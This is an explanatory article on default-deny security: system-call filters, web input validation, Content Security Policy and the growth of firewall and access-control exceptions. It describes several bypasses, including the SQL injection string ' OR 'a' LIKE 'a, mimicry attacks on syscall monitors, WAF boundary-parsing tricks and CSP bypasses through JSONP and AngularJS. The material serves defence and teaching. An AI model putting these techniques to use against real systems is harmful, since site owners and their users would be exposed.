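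1. It finds all the libraries that the program loads.
2. Starting where the program starts, it traces which functions can call which others.
3. It searches every function it has reached for instructions that make system calls, and works out the number of each call.
4. It builds a filter that permits those calls and no others.

The second step is difficult because programs often store the address of a function and call it later, so the tool has to consider every function that the stored address might point to. Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues, in *Temporal System Call Specialization for Attack Surface Reduction*, found a place in the Apache web server where a standard analysis listed 136 possible functions, though only seven could run there. If any of the other 129 leads to execve, the filter will permit execve unnecessarily.

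Better analysis can remove many of these extra calls. In *B-Side*, Thévenon, Nguetchouang and colleagues (2024) ran three tools on 557 Debian programs. Their own tool found an average of 43 calls per program, while two earlier tools averaged 95 and 271.

Analysis can also miss calls. Some programs choose which plug-ins to load only when they run, and sysfilter could identify the plug-in in only about 37% of cases. A user may have to list the others by hand. Confine, a tool that analyses containers, first identifies the programs a container uses. According to Stony Brook University's *About Confine*, it does this by watching the container for 60 seconds, so it can miss programs that run less often.

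### How many kernel flaws a filter blocks

Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues (2020) tested their tool, Confine, on 150 container images. For more than half of the images, it disabled at least 145 of 326 system calls (44%), over three times as many as Docker's default filter blocks. They calculated that disabling these calls made 51 past kernel flaws unreachable.

How much a filter helps depends heavily on which system call a flaw involves. For each of 23 past flaws, DeMarinis and colleagues counted how many of their 30,000 filtered programs could still make the calls needed to exploit it. The table shows five of these flaws.

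| Call involved in the flaw | What the call does | Programs that could still make it |
|---|---|---|
| socket | Prepares a network connection | 63% |
| waitid | Waits for another process to finish | 46% |
| keyctl | Manages stored keys | 9% |
| ptrace | Inspects or controls another process | 0.4% |
| adjtimex | Adjusts the clock | 0.09% |

A filter therefore works very well against flaws in rarely used system calls but badly against flaws in common ones. If the next serious flaw is in the code for network connections, most programs will still be able to reach it.

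Tightening the filter while a program runs can block more system calls. A web server typically opens its network ports and starts its worker processes in the first few moments, then only handles requests. Ghavamnia and colleagues built a tool that switches to a stricter filter after startup. On six servers, it disabled 51% more security-critical calls than methods that remove unused library code for the whole run. It blocked 53 past kernel flaws, including 13 that those methods couldn't.

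Rossi and colleagues ran a similar test with nine servers and 45 kernel flaws, or 405 combinations. By their counts, one filter for the whole run blocked the flaw in 211 combinations (52%), while a filter specific to the request-handling phase blocked it in 250 (62%).

These scores credit a filter for blocking flaws in a call even when the program needs that call and the filter is wrong to refuse it. Kang and colleagues report that their recorded filters blocked a flaw in epoll_ctl for all 71 images, while Confine's filters blocked it for 34. But servers use epoll_ctl to keep track of their connections, and all nine servers that Rossi and colleagues tested needed it. The 71 images contain much the same kind of software, so either the count is wrong or some of those filters would break the programs they protect.

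Kang and colleagues also ran a real attack, which is stronger evidence. It exploited Dirty COW, a Linux flaw from 2016 that lets an ordinary user overwrite read-only files. The attack succeeded in a container with Confine's filter but failed with the researchers' filter, which blocked madvise, a memory-management call the attack needs. However, many programs also use madvise, so the researchers' filters could block it for at most 28 of the 71 images.

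### Attacks that use only permitted calls

In *Tailored Application-specific System Call Tables*, Zeng, Xin and colleagues compared the system calls made by 134 ordinary programs with those made by 120 published pieces of attack code. More than half of the attack code used execve, but fewer than 15% of the programs did. Refusing that call would therefore protect most of the programs against about half of the attacks.

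This result is probably too optimistic. Of the 134 programs, 103 came from a single package of small utilities, which rarely need to start other programs. In the much larger Debian collection, about 55% of programs could call execve. The people who wrote the attack code also had no reason to avoid execve, since most of their targets had no filter.

An attacker who expects a filter can use the calls it permits. A web server has to open files, read them and send data over the network. Someone who takes over the server can use the same three calls to copy a customer database, if the server's user account can read it.

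Some researchers have tried to prevent this by also checking the order of calls. A monitor learns which sequences are normal for a program and raises an alarm at any other. In 2002 David Wagner and Paolo Soto showed how to get past such monitors with mimicry attacks, in which the attacker pads the harmful calls with harmless ones until the whole sequence looks normal. For example, if the monitor expects the program to open a file, the attacker can make the program try to open one that doesn't exist and ignore the error.

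Zeng and colleagues conclude that checking the sequence of system calls adds little protection beyond a plain allowlist. A server repeats one main loop that contains most of its calls, so an attacker can reach almost any of them by padding the sequence with extra calls. The allowlist also raises fewer false alarms and barely slows the server.

### Requests a filter can't read

Many system calls don't contain all the details of a request. When a program opens a file, it gives the kernel the memory address of the file's name. A seccomp filter can read the address but not the name, so it can't allow access to one folder and deny it to another.

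This limit is deliberate. In 2003 Tal Garfinkel described the danger of reading such details from a program's memory. After a filter checks a file name and finds it harmless, another part of the same program could replace the name before the kernel uses it. The kernel would then open a file that the filter never approved.

The limit caused trouble for Docker after researchers disclosed Copy Fail on 29 April 2026. This kernel flaw lets an ordinary user alter the contents of files in memory that the whole machine shares. The attack requires a rare type of socket (a connection point for sending and receiving data) that Docker's default filter permitted. Docker (2026) describes its response in *Mitigating CVE-2026-31431 ("Copy Fail") in Docker Engine*.

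A filter could easily block the rare socket type in the normal socket call, because the type is one of the numbers it can read. But Linux has an older call, socketcall, which passes only the address of a list containing the type, so a filter can't read it. Docker's maintainers assumed that few programs still used socketcall, so they blocked it completely. This broke networking for many 32-bit programs, including some games.

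The next release permitted socketcall again and blocked the rare sockets with AppArmor and SELinux. These mandatory access control systems enforce central rules that ordinary users and programs can't change. They check the request when the kernel creates the socket, whichever call the program used. On a machine that runs neither system, a container can still reach the flaw through socketcall until someone updates the kernel. Cormack's *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"* had already withdrawn an earlier Docker restriction because programs could use socketcall to get around it.

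New interfaces can avoid a filter more completely. In 2019 Linux added io_uring, which lets a program write requests into a queue in memory that it shares with the kernel. A program that opens a file this way never makes the usual call for opening files, so a rule that refuses that call has no effect. A filter can stop this only by refusing the three calls that set up and run the queue. Docker's default filter refuses them, but the reason Docker gives is that attackers have used flaws in io_uring to escape from containers. An allowlist written before 2019 would have refused these calls without any change.

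### When a library update breaks a filter

A filter can stop working properly even if nobody changes the program it protects. In 2021, a new version of glibc, the standard library that most Linux programs use, began to create threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) with a new system call, clone3. Docker's filter didn't list clone3, so it returned its usual "permission denied" error. Programs in containers built on new versions of Fedora and Ubuntu then couldn't create threads on computers with an older version of Docker.

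Docker's maintainers couldn't simply permit clone3, because the filter can't detect when a program uses it to create a new namespace, a separate view of the system in which the program may gain extra powers. The filter blocks this use of the older call, clone, by checking a number in the call. With clone3, the same information is in memory that the filter can't read.

Docker changed the error its filter returns for clone3 to ENOSYS, the error old kernels return because they don't have the call. This error makes glibc fall back to clone, so programs can create threads and the filter can still check the arguments they pass.

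Moving a program to another computer can have a similar effect. On many machines, a program can read the time without making a system call, through a shortcut the kernel places in the program's memory, but on others it has to make the call. The Linux kernel documentation advises developers to test their filters with the shortcut turned off, because a filter based on calls recorded on one machine may fail on another.

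OpenBSD has less trouble with library updates because its developers maintain the kernel and the standard library together. If the library starts to use a new call, they can add it to an existing group, and programs don't have to change their promises. Changing the set of groups is harder. OpenBSD has removed a group that gave programs limited access to temporary files, and programs that still request it get an error until their developers choose a replacement.

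## Checking input to web applications

Unlike a system-call filter, which checks numbered requests with fixed meanings, a web application has to accept text from strangers, and the same characters can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Developers have tried checking this text with blocklists and allowlists, but they often don't need to judge whether it is safe.

### When data becomes instructions

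Many websites keep their records in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by surname. When someone types "Smith", the program inserts the name into a ready-made command:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

The apostrophes mark where the surname begins and ends. If an attacker types `' OR 'a' LIKE 'a` instead of a name, the command becomes:

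`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = '' OR 'a' LIKE 'a'`

The attacker's first apostrophe ends the surname early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since "a" always matches "a", the condition is true for every record, so the website displays every customer's record. A customer named O'Brien triggers the same flaw by accident. The apostrophe in the name makes the command invalid, and the search fails.

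This attack is called SQL injection. *Input validation*, a page in Mozilla's MDN documentation for web developers, explains that injection attacks trick a site into running someone's input as code or as a command. Cross-site scripting is an injection attack that targets a visitor's browser. An attacker posts a comment that contains a script, the site includes the comment in its page, and the browser runs the script as though the site's developers had written it. The script can then do whatever the visitor could do on that site.

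### Filtering a postcode and a surname

A blocklist filter looks for known signs of an attack. For example, *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that refuses any value containing "DROP TABLE", a command that deletes part of a database. This rule wouldn't stop the attack on the surname search, which contains neither word, but it would refuse a harmless question about the command on a programming forum.

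Some filters remove only the suspicious text, which can create the same text they are meant to remove. Okta, a company that sells login software, gives the example of `<scr<scriptipt`. If a filter removes `<script` once, the remaining pieces form `<script` again. The filter has to repeat the removal until nothing changes.

An allowlist pattern works well for a postcode. A German postcode is exactly five digits, so a developer can write the pattern as `^[0-9]{5}$` without knowing anything about attacks. It permits 100,000 values, none of which contains an apostrophe that could end a quoted string early. The pattern would refuse a British customer's postcode, but the form can ask for the country first and then apply the matching pattern.

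A pattern for surnames is much harder to write. If it permits only the letters A to Z, it rejects O'Brien, Smith-Jones, de la Cruz and Müller. The developer can add apostrophes, hyphens, spaces and accented letters, but the pattern then permits `' OR 'a' LIKE 'a`, which contains only letters, spaces and apostrophes.

Free text is harder still to check. *WAPP* (2026), a study partly by researchers at the security company Cyshield, tested a tool that learns from a site's traffic which values each field should permit. The researchers tried the resulting patterns on small test applications.

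| Field | Legitimate values refused, out of 50 | Attacks permitted, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 0 | 0 |
| Product search | 7 | 0 |
| Comment | 39 | 0 |
| Comment, with a pattern written by a language model | 13 | 2 |

The tool permitted a punctuation mark only if it appeared in at least 90% of the values the tool had learned from. Only 73% of comments contained a full stop and 47% a comma, so the tool refused "Great product, arrived on time!" A person would probably write a more sensible pattern, but the language model's more lenient pattern still refused a quarter of the honest comments and let in two attacks.

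Attackers can also weaken an allowlist learned from live traffic by sending some of that traffic themselves. With the tool's protections switched off, about ten malicious values among 990 harmless ones were enough to make the pattern for a username field permit all ten test attacks. With two malicious values, the pattern permitted about one attack in six. Switching the protections on stopped the attacks, but the pattern then refused 12 of 15 legitimate usernames.

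### Keeping data apart from instructions

A parameterised query avoids the problem by sending the command and the data separately:

1. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder, such as `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?`.
2. The database works out the structure of the command.
3. The program sends the surname, and the database uses it only as a value to compare with its records.

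If an attacker types `' OR 'a' LIKE 'a`, the database searches for a customer with that surname and finds none. A search for O'Brien now works too. The developer no longer has to trade false denials against false permissions, because nothing the user types can change the command.

Output encoding does a similar job for web pages. Before adding a comment to a page, the program replaces each `<` with `&lt;`, which browsers display as "<" without treating it as the start of an HTML tag. Any script an attacker put in the comment appears as text and doesn't run. Text inside a link or a script needs different encoding. The program that builds the page can choose the right encoding because it determines where the comment goes. A filter that checks the comment when it arrives may not be able to, because the site could later use the same comment in a web page, an email and a spreadsheet.

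Both methods have gaps. A placeholder can stand for a value but not a column name, so if users can choose how to sort a table, the developer should check their choice against a short allowlist of columns. Parameterised queries also don't prevent nonsensical values, such as an order for minus five books. GitHub's *Validate all the things* (2022) recommends input validation as perhaps the most useful security habit, but acknowledges that it is "only a secondary defense" against such attacks.

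### Cleaning HTML from users

Some sites let users write formatted text with headings, links and bold type. Encoding this text would display the raw HTML code instead of the formatting. OWASP's *C5* (2018), guidance from a web security non-profit, warns that HTML is too complex for pattern matching and recommends using a library that parses and cleans the text.

An HTML sanitiser is a library that typically parses HTML into a tree of elements, keeps those on an allowlist and discards the rest. It might keep paragraphs, links and bold type but remove scripts. It then converts the tree back to HTML.

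The visitor's browser then parses the sanitised HTML. Browsers try to repair badly formed HTML instead of rejecting it, and if a browser repairs it differently from the sanitiser, text that the sanitiser parsed as a harmless label can become a script. Even a perfectly chosen allowlist doesn't help if the sanitiser and the browser produce different elements from the same HTML. A sanitiser that runs in the browser can use the browser's own parser, which removes many of these differences, but the browser can still parse the same text differently in another part of the page.

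### Web application firewalls

A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach a website. Most use a blocklist of attack patterns. A firewall can parse a request differently than the application does.

Akhavani and colleagues looked for such disagreements by generating 373,670 requests. Each contained a simple attack that the firewalls normally blocked. The researchers left the attack unchanged and altered the parts of the request around it. In one example, the request contains several sections, and its header names the marker that separates them:

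1. The header gives one marker, "fake-boundary", and then a second, "real-boundary", split into two pieces.
2. The firewall uses the first marker and finds only harmless text.
3. The application follows an internet standard that lets it join the two pieces. It uses "real-boundary" and finds a section containing the attack.

The researchers found 1,207 distinct bypasses across combinations of firewalls and programming frameworks. According to the abstract, these affected all five firewalls tested, but a table in the paper lists none for Amazon's. The attacks might not work on every site behind the other four firewalls, but the researchers found that more than 90% of a few dozen popular websites accepted the same form in either of two formats. So an attacker can often choose the format that the firewall handles badly.

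To fix this, the researchers built a program that checks each request strictly against the standards before it reaches the firewall. The program corrected or blocked every bypass they had found. This applies default-deny to the format of a request, whose permitted forms are much easier to define than those of a comment.

Blocklist rules also miss attacks that the firewall parses correctly. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) tested ModSecurity, a widely used free firewall, with its default rules. An automated scanner sent 901 SQL injection inputs to a practice website, and the firewall missed 109 (12%). The study presents a competing detector. Some of the 109 inputs might not have worked against a real site.

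In *WAPP*, a firewall with a similar set of rules blocked all five SQL injection variants but let through five of the six other attacks. Allowlist patterns for a page number and a simple search term then stopped the five that had got through. However, in another test, 12 of 100 attacks got past the patterns by changing the web address so that no pattern applied. Each pattern blocked unlisted values only in its own field, and the firewall still applied default-allow to requests to other addresses.

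A firewall rule can protect a site until its developers fix the vulnerability, but it is a poor substitute for the fix. An attacker may be able to disguise an SQL injection to get past the rule, whereas a parameterised query stops the injection however it is disguised.

### A list of permitted scripts

Developers sometimes forget to encode a piece of text, and Content Security Policy (CSP) is meant to limit the damage. A website sends the policy with a page, and the browser enforces it. For example, the policy `script-src 'self' maps.example` permits scripts from the website itself and from maps.example. The browser blocks scripts from other hosts. It also blocks inline scripts, which are written directly into the page, because it can't distinguish the developer's from an attacker's.

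CSP applies default-deny only to the kinds of content a policy covers. If a policy lists hosts for scripts but has no rule for plug-ins and no general rule, plug-ins can come from anywhere. That used to matter a great deal because plug-ins such as Flash could run their own scripts.

*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) is the largest study of how well these allowlists work. It covered policies on about 1.68 million hosts, found through Google's search index. Many hosts shared the same policy, so there were 26,011 distinct policies. An attacker who could insert HTML into a page could bypass 94.72% of these distinct policies.

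That figure combines two kinds of failure. The first is an option that permits all inline scripts or scripts from any host, which in effect turns the allowlist off. The second is an allowlist that includes a host attackers can exploit. Many policies had both. Of the 26,011 policies, 84.38% permitted all inline scripts through an option called "unsafe-inline", and 75.81% listed an exploitable host.

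The study's figures for the 22,425 policies that sites enforced and that could restrict scripts make it possible to separate the two:

| Result | Policies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The policy permitted all inline scripts or scripts from any host | 19,988 | 89.1% |
| It had neither option, but the researchers could still bypass it | 1,244 | 5.5% |
| The researchers found no bypass | 1,193 | 5.3% |

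Most of the 94.72% therefore comes from policies whose authors had given up the restriction. The 2,437 policies in the last two rows are a fairer test of allowlists. The researchers could bypass 51% of these, and 42% listed an exploitable host. Most of the policies with unsafe options also listed such a host, so removing those options wouldn't have been enough to secure them.

Sites had a practical reason to permit inline scripts. Many pages contain event handlers, small pieces of code that run when a visitor clicks something, and developers would have had to rewrite all of them, though the code often isn't theirs. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) cites a finding by Steffens and colleagues that 86% of sites needed "unsafe-inline" because scripts on their pages added event handlers.

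### How a trusted host helps an attacker

An attacker can exploit a listed host even if the host isn't malicious. Many listed hosts offer data through JSONP, in which the host returns a script that passes the data to a function. The website chooses the function by including its name in the web address it requests. An attacker can insert a script element into the page that requests the same address with malicious code in place of the name. The browser runs the returned script because it comes from a listed host.

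An attacker can also use AngularJS, a popular library that runs expressions it finds in a page. If any listed host has a copy, the attacker can load it and add malicious expressions to the page as ordinary text. AngularJS is then an interpreter on the allowlist, like PowerShell on an office computer. Of the 15 most commonly listed hosts, 14 allowed some kind of bypass, two of them only if the policy also included another unsafe option.

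Developers can list a particular folder or file instead of a whole host, but browsers ignore the folder or file path when a request arrives through a redirect. An attacker who finds a redirecting page on one listed host can use it to load any script from another listed host.

The risk grows quickly with the length of the list. Short lists were fairly safe, but the median policy listed 12 hosts, and Weichselbaum and colleagues could bypass 94.8% of policies of that length. Suppose each host has the same chance *q* of being exploitable, independently of the others. A list of *n* hosts then has at least one exploitable host with probability

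1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 22%, the probability is 22% for one host, just over half for three and about 95% for 12. Real lists aren't random, since many sites list the same Google hosts, but the formula shows how a modest risk per entry can make a long list almost useless. Cleaning up the most popular hosts would barely have helped, because attackers could still have bypassed 66% of all the policies even if the ten worst hosts had removed their JSONP addresses and copies of AngularJS.

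### Years of list upkeep

*Complex Security Policy?* (Roth, Barron and colleagues, 2020) used the Internet Archive to follow 10,000 popular websites from 2012 to 2018. CSP has a report-only mode, similar to an allowlist's audit mode, in which the browser reports violations without blocking anything. The researchers found 449 sites that used it to test a policy restricting content. Of these, 251 (56%) never enforced any policy according to the paper's introduction, or 233 (52%) according to a later section. Only 130 of the 449 went on to enforce a policy that restricted content.

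Airbnb's experience shows how much work an allowlist could take. It began testing a list of 17 hosts in November 2014. The list had grown to 21 by the following March, and a day later Airbnb permitted scripts from any host with a secure connection. It enforced a policy from 1 May 2015, withdrew it on 9 May and restored it on 22 May. Over the next two and a half years it changed the policy 222 times to keep up with its own inline scripts, while still accepting scripts from any secure host. Airbnb enforced a limited list for good in March 2018, more than three years after testing began.

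Other sites gave up on CSP. ResearchGate, a network for scientists, tried 29 versions of its policy before it returned to report-only mode in September 2018, and it dropped CSP two months later. Roth and colleagues examined 63 sites that had abandoned content restrictions. On 15 of them, they found content that violated the site's own policy, in most cases because of code from another company. Another 25 had kept adding to their lists of allowed outside hosts, which suggests that maintaining the policy was the problem.

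A list could also become unsafe without anyone changing it. Of 373 sites that listed hosts for scripts, 50 (13%) allowed scripts from a domain name that had expired, contained an apparent typo or led to a private network address. The restaurant guide Zomato listed a name that had expired 39 days earlier. Anyone could have registered it and served scripts that Zomato's policy would permit.

A few sites did succeed. At the end of the study, 40 sites had a policy without the obvious unsafe options. GitHub had moved all its scripts to one address that it controlled, so its list had a single entry.

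### A token on each approved script

Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed replacing the list of hosts with a nonce, a random value that the site uses only once:

1. Each time someone loads the page, the website generates a new nonce.
2. It puts the nonce in the policy and on every script element that its developers wrote.
3. The browser runs only scripts that carry the right nonce.
4. An attacker's script doesn't run, because the attacker couldn't know the nonce when inserting it.

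A list of hosts permits a script because of where it comes from, and an attacker can point to the same place. A nonce shows that the website itself put the script in the page, so it works rather like a capability, a token that itself grants permission. The JSONP address still exists, but the attacker's request for it has no nonce. De Ryck emphasises in *Demystifying CSP for modern applications* that the nonce must be unpredictable and change on every page load. A server that caches a page and sends everyone the same copy would reveal the nonce to attackers.

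Approved scripts often load further scripts, which wouldn't have the nonce, so the researchers added an option called "strict-dynamic", which lets an approved script pass its permission on to the scripts it loads. They used this kind of policy on Google's Maps Activities page to replace a list that had needed five major changes in 2015 and still included an exploitable address. The new policy had needed no changes by the time they published.

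When approved scripts can pass on their permission, the site no longer controls which hosts its scripts load code from. If an attacker can influence the address an approved script loads code from, the browser will run whatever is there. Developers still have to rewrite their event handlers. Sites that also want to restrict hosts can send two policies, one with a nonce and one with a list of hosts, and the browser will run only scripts that satisfy both.

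### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

The share of sites with a policy rose from 18.5% in 2024 to 21.9% in 2025, according to *Security*, a chapter of the Web Almanac, a regular survey of the web. In *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, Helme (2026) found policies on 170,057 of 819,002 popular sites (20.8%), up from 1,365 sites in 2015.

The two surveys seem to disagree about how strong the policies are:

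| | Web Almanac, 2025 | Helme, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of | policies with a rule for scripts | all policies |
| "unsafe-inline" | 92% | 46.8% |
| Nonce | about 20% | 24.7% |
| "strict-dynamic" | about 10% | 1.6% |

Much of the difference in the first row probably comes from what each survey counted. About half of all policies contain rules for other purposes, such as requiring secure connections or stopping other sites from displaying the page inside their own. Many of these don't restrict scripts, so they don't need "unsafe-inline". The 92% also overstates the number of weak policies. Modern browsers ignore "unsafe-inline" when a policy has a nonce, and sites often include both so that their pages still work in old browsers.

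Even so, most sites that restrict scripts still don't use nonces, a decade after Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended them. Some evidence suggests that the change is worth the effort. Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting* (2026) says that cross-site scripting's share of Google's payments to outside researchers for reporting flaws fell from 30% in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023, and credits Google's move to CSP. But Report URI, which Helme runs, sells tools for managing these policies, and the share could also have fallen because Google improved its other defences or paid more for other kinds of flaw.

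## How rule sets grow and exceptions pile up

A default-deny policy tends to become more permissive with use. When it refuses a legitimate request, someone complains, and an administrator adds an exception to allow it. Administrators rarely remove exceptions that are no longer needed, because these don't interrupt anyone's work and so nobody complains about them.

Saltzer and Schroeder argued for default-deny on the grounds that users quickly notice when access is wrongly refused, but may not notice when it is wrongly allowed. Over several years, however, this also makes the policy more permissive, because administrators respond to complaints by adding missing permissions, and nobody complains about unneeded ones.

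Suppose a company adds 100 exceptions a year and needs each for two years. If nobody removes any, the list has 1,000 exceptions after ten years, and the company needs only the 200 most recent. The other 800 are allowlist bloat, although each was correct when someone added it. Bloat also includes entries broader than the need they serve. The steady accumulation of exceptions is called exception creep. It also affected the websites that kept adding hosts to their script policies.

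An old exception can become dangerous without anyone changing it. If a firewall still admits a supplier whose contract ended three years ago, an attacker who breaks into the supplier's network can use the same opening. Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues (2025) write in *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* that excess permissions often go unnoticed until a permission review, a test break-in or a real attack reveals them.

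### Errors in corporate firewalls

Companies keep their firewall rules secret, so outsiders can rarely count the mistakes in them. Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, examined 84 corporate rule sets collected between 2003 and 2005. He checked each for 36 kinds of error that violate well-established security guidelines.

More than 60% of the firewalls had a rule that let at least some sources reach any destination using any service. Such a rule restores default-allow for those sources. Many narrower rules were also too broad. For example, more than 45% of the firewalls let incoming email reach over 256 addresses, though few companies have close to that many mail servers. 42% let in Microsoft's NetBIOS services, which several internet worms had used to spread.

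Wool also found more kinds of error in more complex rule sets. For firewalls made by Check Point, he measured complexity as

FC = (rules × interfaces) + objects.

An interface connects the firewall to a network, and an object is a named address or group of addresses that rules can refer to. The line that best fits the data is

errors ≈ 8.29 log₁₀(FC) − 10.45,

which Wool rounds to 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10. The median Check Point figures were 79 rules, 4 interfaces and 572 objects. A firewall with those values has an FC of 79 × 4 + 572 = 888, and the formula predicts about 14 of the 36 kinds of error. If the number of rules doubles to 158, FC rises to 1,204 and the prediction to about 15.

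The increase of one error for 79 more rules may understate the increase in bad rules, because Wool counted each kind of error once, however many rules contained it. A firewall with ten rules that admit any service scores the same as a firewall with one such rule. He argued that an attacker needs only one way in, so the number of bad rules is a better measure of the work of fixing them than of the risk. The score is therefore a poor measure of exception creep, since a company could double its bad rules without changing its score.

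The formula compares different firewalls rather than following any of them over time, so it can't show that growth caused the errors. Companies with complicated networks may also have other problems. An earlier study, Wool (2004), *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, gives some indirect evidence about age. It checked 37 rule sets from 2000 and 2001 for 12 kinds of error. Firewalls on Sun computers tended to have more errors than the others, and Wool suggested that they had longer histories and had been managed by more administrators.

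Check Point had also made its default settings safer during that period. Wool hoped that this would remove up to five errors per firewall, but the average fell only from 9.63 to 7.17. He thought this was probably because companies that upgraded an existing firewall kept their old rules, so only those that started afresh got the full benefit.

Neither sample was random. The 84 rule sets came from companies that used software from AlgoSec, a firm Wool cofounded, to check their firewalls. He acknowledged that these companies might have unusually complex and badly configured firewalls. The data are also more than 20 years old, so the 60% figure isn't a reliable estimate for firewalls today.

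Wool recommends giving a new part of the network its own small firewall instead of adding it to the main one. Suppose the new part needs 20 rules and 60 objects. Adding them and a fifth interface to the firewall in the example raises its predicted errors from about 14 to 15. A separate firewall with the same rules and objects and two interfaces has an FC of 100 and about six predicted errors. By this estimate, the new part of the network is much safer behind its own firewall, but the old part is hardly better off. The company would also have two rule sets to maintain.

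### How administrators fix a refusal

Some exceptions are too broad from the start. In *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, Xu and colleagues (2017) studied 486 real cases of administrators responding to a system that refused legitimate access, including questions and answers from online forums and mailing lists. In 38.1% of cases, the solution granted too much access.

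Many of these mistakes came from trial and error. A typical case might go like this:

1. A website refuses to show a page, and its log says only "permission denied".
2. The administrator makes the page's file readable by everyone. The website still refuses.
3. The administrator does the same for the folder, and then for every folder above it.
4. The page appears, and the administrator moves on to other work.

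Perhaps only one folder needed a small change. The administrator cannot easily tell which one, and has no pressing reason to find out once the page works, so all the changes stay. Xu and colleagues consider inadequate feedback from software a fundamental cause of this behaviour.

The 38.1% figure probably doesn't apply to refusals in general, because an administrator who immediately sees the right fix has no reason to post a question. But bad advice on a forum can reach many more people than the one who asked.

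Administrators still struggle with access control. *From Paranoia to Compliance* (Busch, Klostermeyer et al., 2026) analysed 316 posts from 2017 to 2023 about making systems more secure, and found access control among the most challenging subjects. *Mapping the Cloud* (2026) covers about 251,900 Stack Overflow posts on security and privacy, and reports problems with authentication and access control in every use of cloud services it identified. These studies can't show how many unneeded permissions exist, because people don't ask for help with a permission that works.

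### Clearer messages and narrower repairs

If poor feedback leads administrators to grant too much access, better feedback should help. *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) examined what five widely used server programs log when they refuse a request. Depending on the program, between 14% and 65% of the places in the code that could refuse a request logged nothing under default settings. Many of the existing messages left out who made the request, what they tried to do or which resource they wanted.

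The researchers built a tool that finds these gaps and identifies the missing information. They then gave 32 system administrators six realistic problems to solve, showing half of them the original messages and the other half improved ones. In one problem, a database user needed only one uncommon right, REFERENCES, on one table. The original message said that the database had denied permission but didn't name the right. Half of the participants who saw it gave the user every right on the table, including the right to delete data.

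In a second experiment, Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023), in *Multiview*, tested a tool that suggests repairs. It works on a copy of the system:

1. It switches access checks off and on, repeating the refused request each time, to find the rules responsible.
2. It tries different ways of changing those rules and keeps the ones that grant the least.
3. It lists the other requests that each change would allow.
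4. The administrator chooses a change.

Eleven professionals and nine graduate students each solved five problems, some with the tool's report and some without. In one problem, a student volunteer needed to see this year's applications to a university. Of the ten participants who had no report, four made the volunteer an admissions officer, which also gave the volunteer access to applicants' financial records.

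Both experiments found large differences:

| Help given | Insecure fixes without it | Insecure fixes with it | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved messages | 27 of 96 | 1 of 96 | 64% |
| Suggested repairs | 22 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 62% |

The participant who made a mistake despite the suggested repairs also turned the volunteer into an admissions officer, having ignored the list of consequences.

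Both experiments were small, and the researchers were testing their own tools. In the second, a single security expert judged which fixes were insecure. But the effects are too large to dismiss. Administrators with better information made narrower changes and finished sooner, which contradicts the idea that they grant too much access mainly because they don't care.

Improved messages are probably easier to adopt, because the developers of each program can write them once for all its users. Developers accepted 70 of the 114 proposed messages. On a website that refused 13% of requests, the extra logging slowed the server by only 4.7%. The repair tool needs more preparation for each type of software, but it gave useful results in 89 of 112 real cases. Neither approach removes an exception when it is no longer needed.

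### Testing a change before making it

An administrator can also check a proposed exception for side effects. Xiang and colleagues built a tool that runs a web application under both the current and the proposed rules, using the real data without altering it. The tool reports every request that gets a different answer.

The researchers tested the tool on 193 publicly available packages of five popular web applications, all modified by third parties. It compared the packages with the official versions and found 168 vulnerabilities in 72 of them. In one, the maintainer had added database files and a rule to block downloads of files ending in ".sql". The rule didn't match a compressed copy ending in ".sql.gz", so anyone could download the users' data and the administrator's account details.

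The researchers reported 135 of the vulnerabilities. Maintainers confirmed 54 and rejected eight, sometimes because they had made the data public on purpose. The tool can detect that an answer has changed, but a person must decide whether the change is right. It flagged 874 risky changes, an average of four to five per package, which seems manageable to review.

A test like this can catch a mistake in the rules only if it tries a request that the mistake affects. Xiang and colleagues made random changes to the rules of five working systems and compared two sources of test requests. Trying every combination of user, action and resource caught all the changes. Repeating requests from the systems' logs caught about 80% on part of Wikipedia and on a university course website, 15% at a research centre and 11% at a research group. It caught none at a company whose log covered only 1.4 days.

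Replaying past requests is especially unsuitable for finding excess permissions. If nobody has tried to download the database, replaying the log won't reveal that the download now works. Trying every combination of user, action and resource avoids this problem, though someone has to specify them. The tests took under ten minutes on four of the systems and 1.2 hours on Wikipedia.

### Emergency overrides that become routine

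Hospitals face a harder version of the problem, because wrongly denying access can harm a patient. Many let staff override a refusal, and log each override for later review. A doctor called to an unfamiliar patient can then open the patient's record without waiting for an administrator to add an exception.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed access logs from a Norwegian hospital's electronic patient records. They found that staff used the override mechanisms too often, and in too many parts of the hospital, to count as exceptions. The list of permissions had not grown, but in practice the hospital had moved towards a default-allow policy that logged who viewed patient records.

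Frequent overrides also make the record less useful. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 overrides a month, five of them by staff looking up a neighbour or a celebrity. At ten minutes per override, an auditor would need nearly 1,700 hours to check them all, compared with a little over eight hours if there were only 50.

Administrators usually reduce overrides by adding permissions. If the night staff on one ward override the same refusal every evening, they probably need ordinary access to those records, and the override log is good evidence for granting it. A longer allowlist can therefore be stricter in practice, as long as the new entries match regular needs and the remaining overrides are rare enough for someone to examine.

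### Removing permissions that nobody uses

Usage-based pruning removes entries that nobody has used for a set period, such as 90 days. Administrators can identify these entries from usage data, but not from complaints. Cloud services suit this method because they can record which permissions each user or program uses.

The share of permissions that go unused can be a misleading measure of bloat. Suppose an employee's role covers 1,000 actions and the employee uses 50 of them. Then 95% of the permissions are unused, even though the list has only one entry, which the employee needs every day. The remedy is to narrow the role rather than delete it. The percentage also gives the right to read a file's name the same weight as the right to erase every backup. Firms that sell pruning tools have an incentive to quote a high figure.

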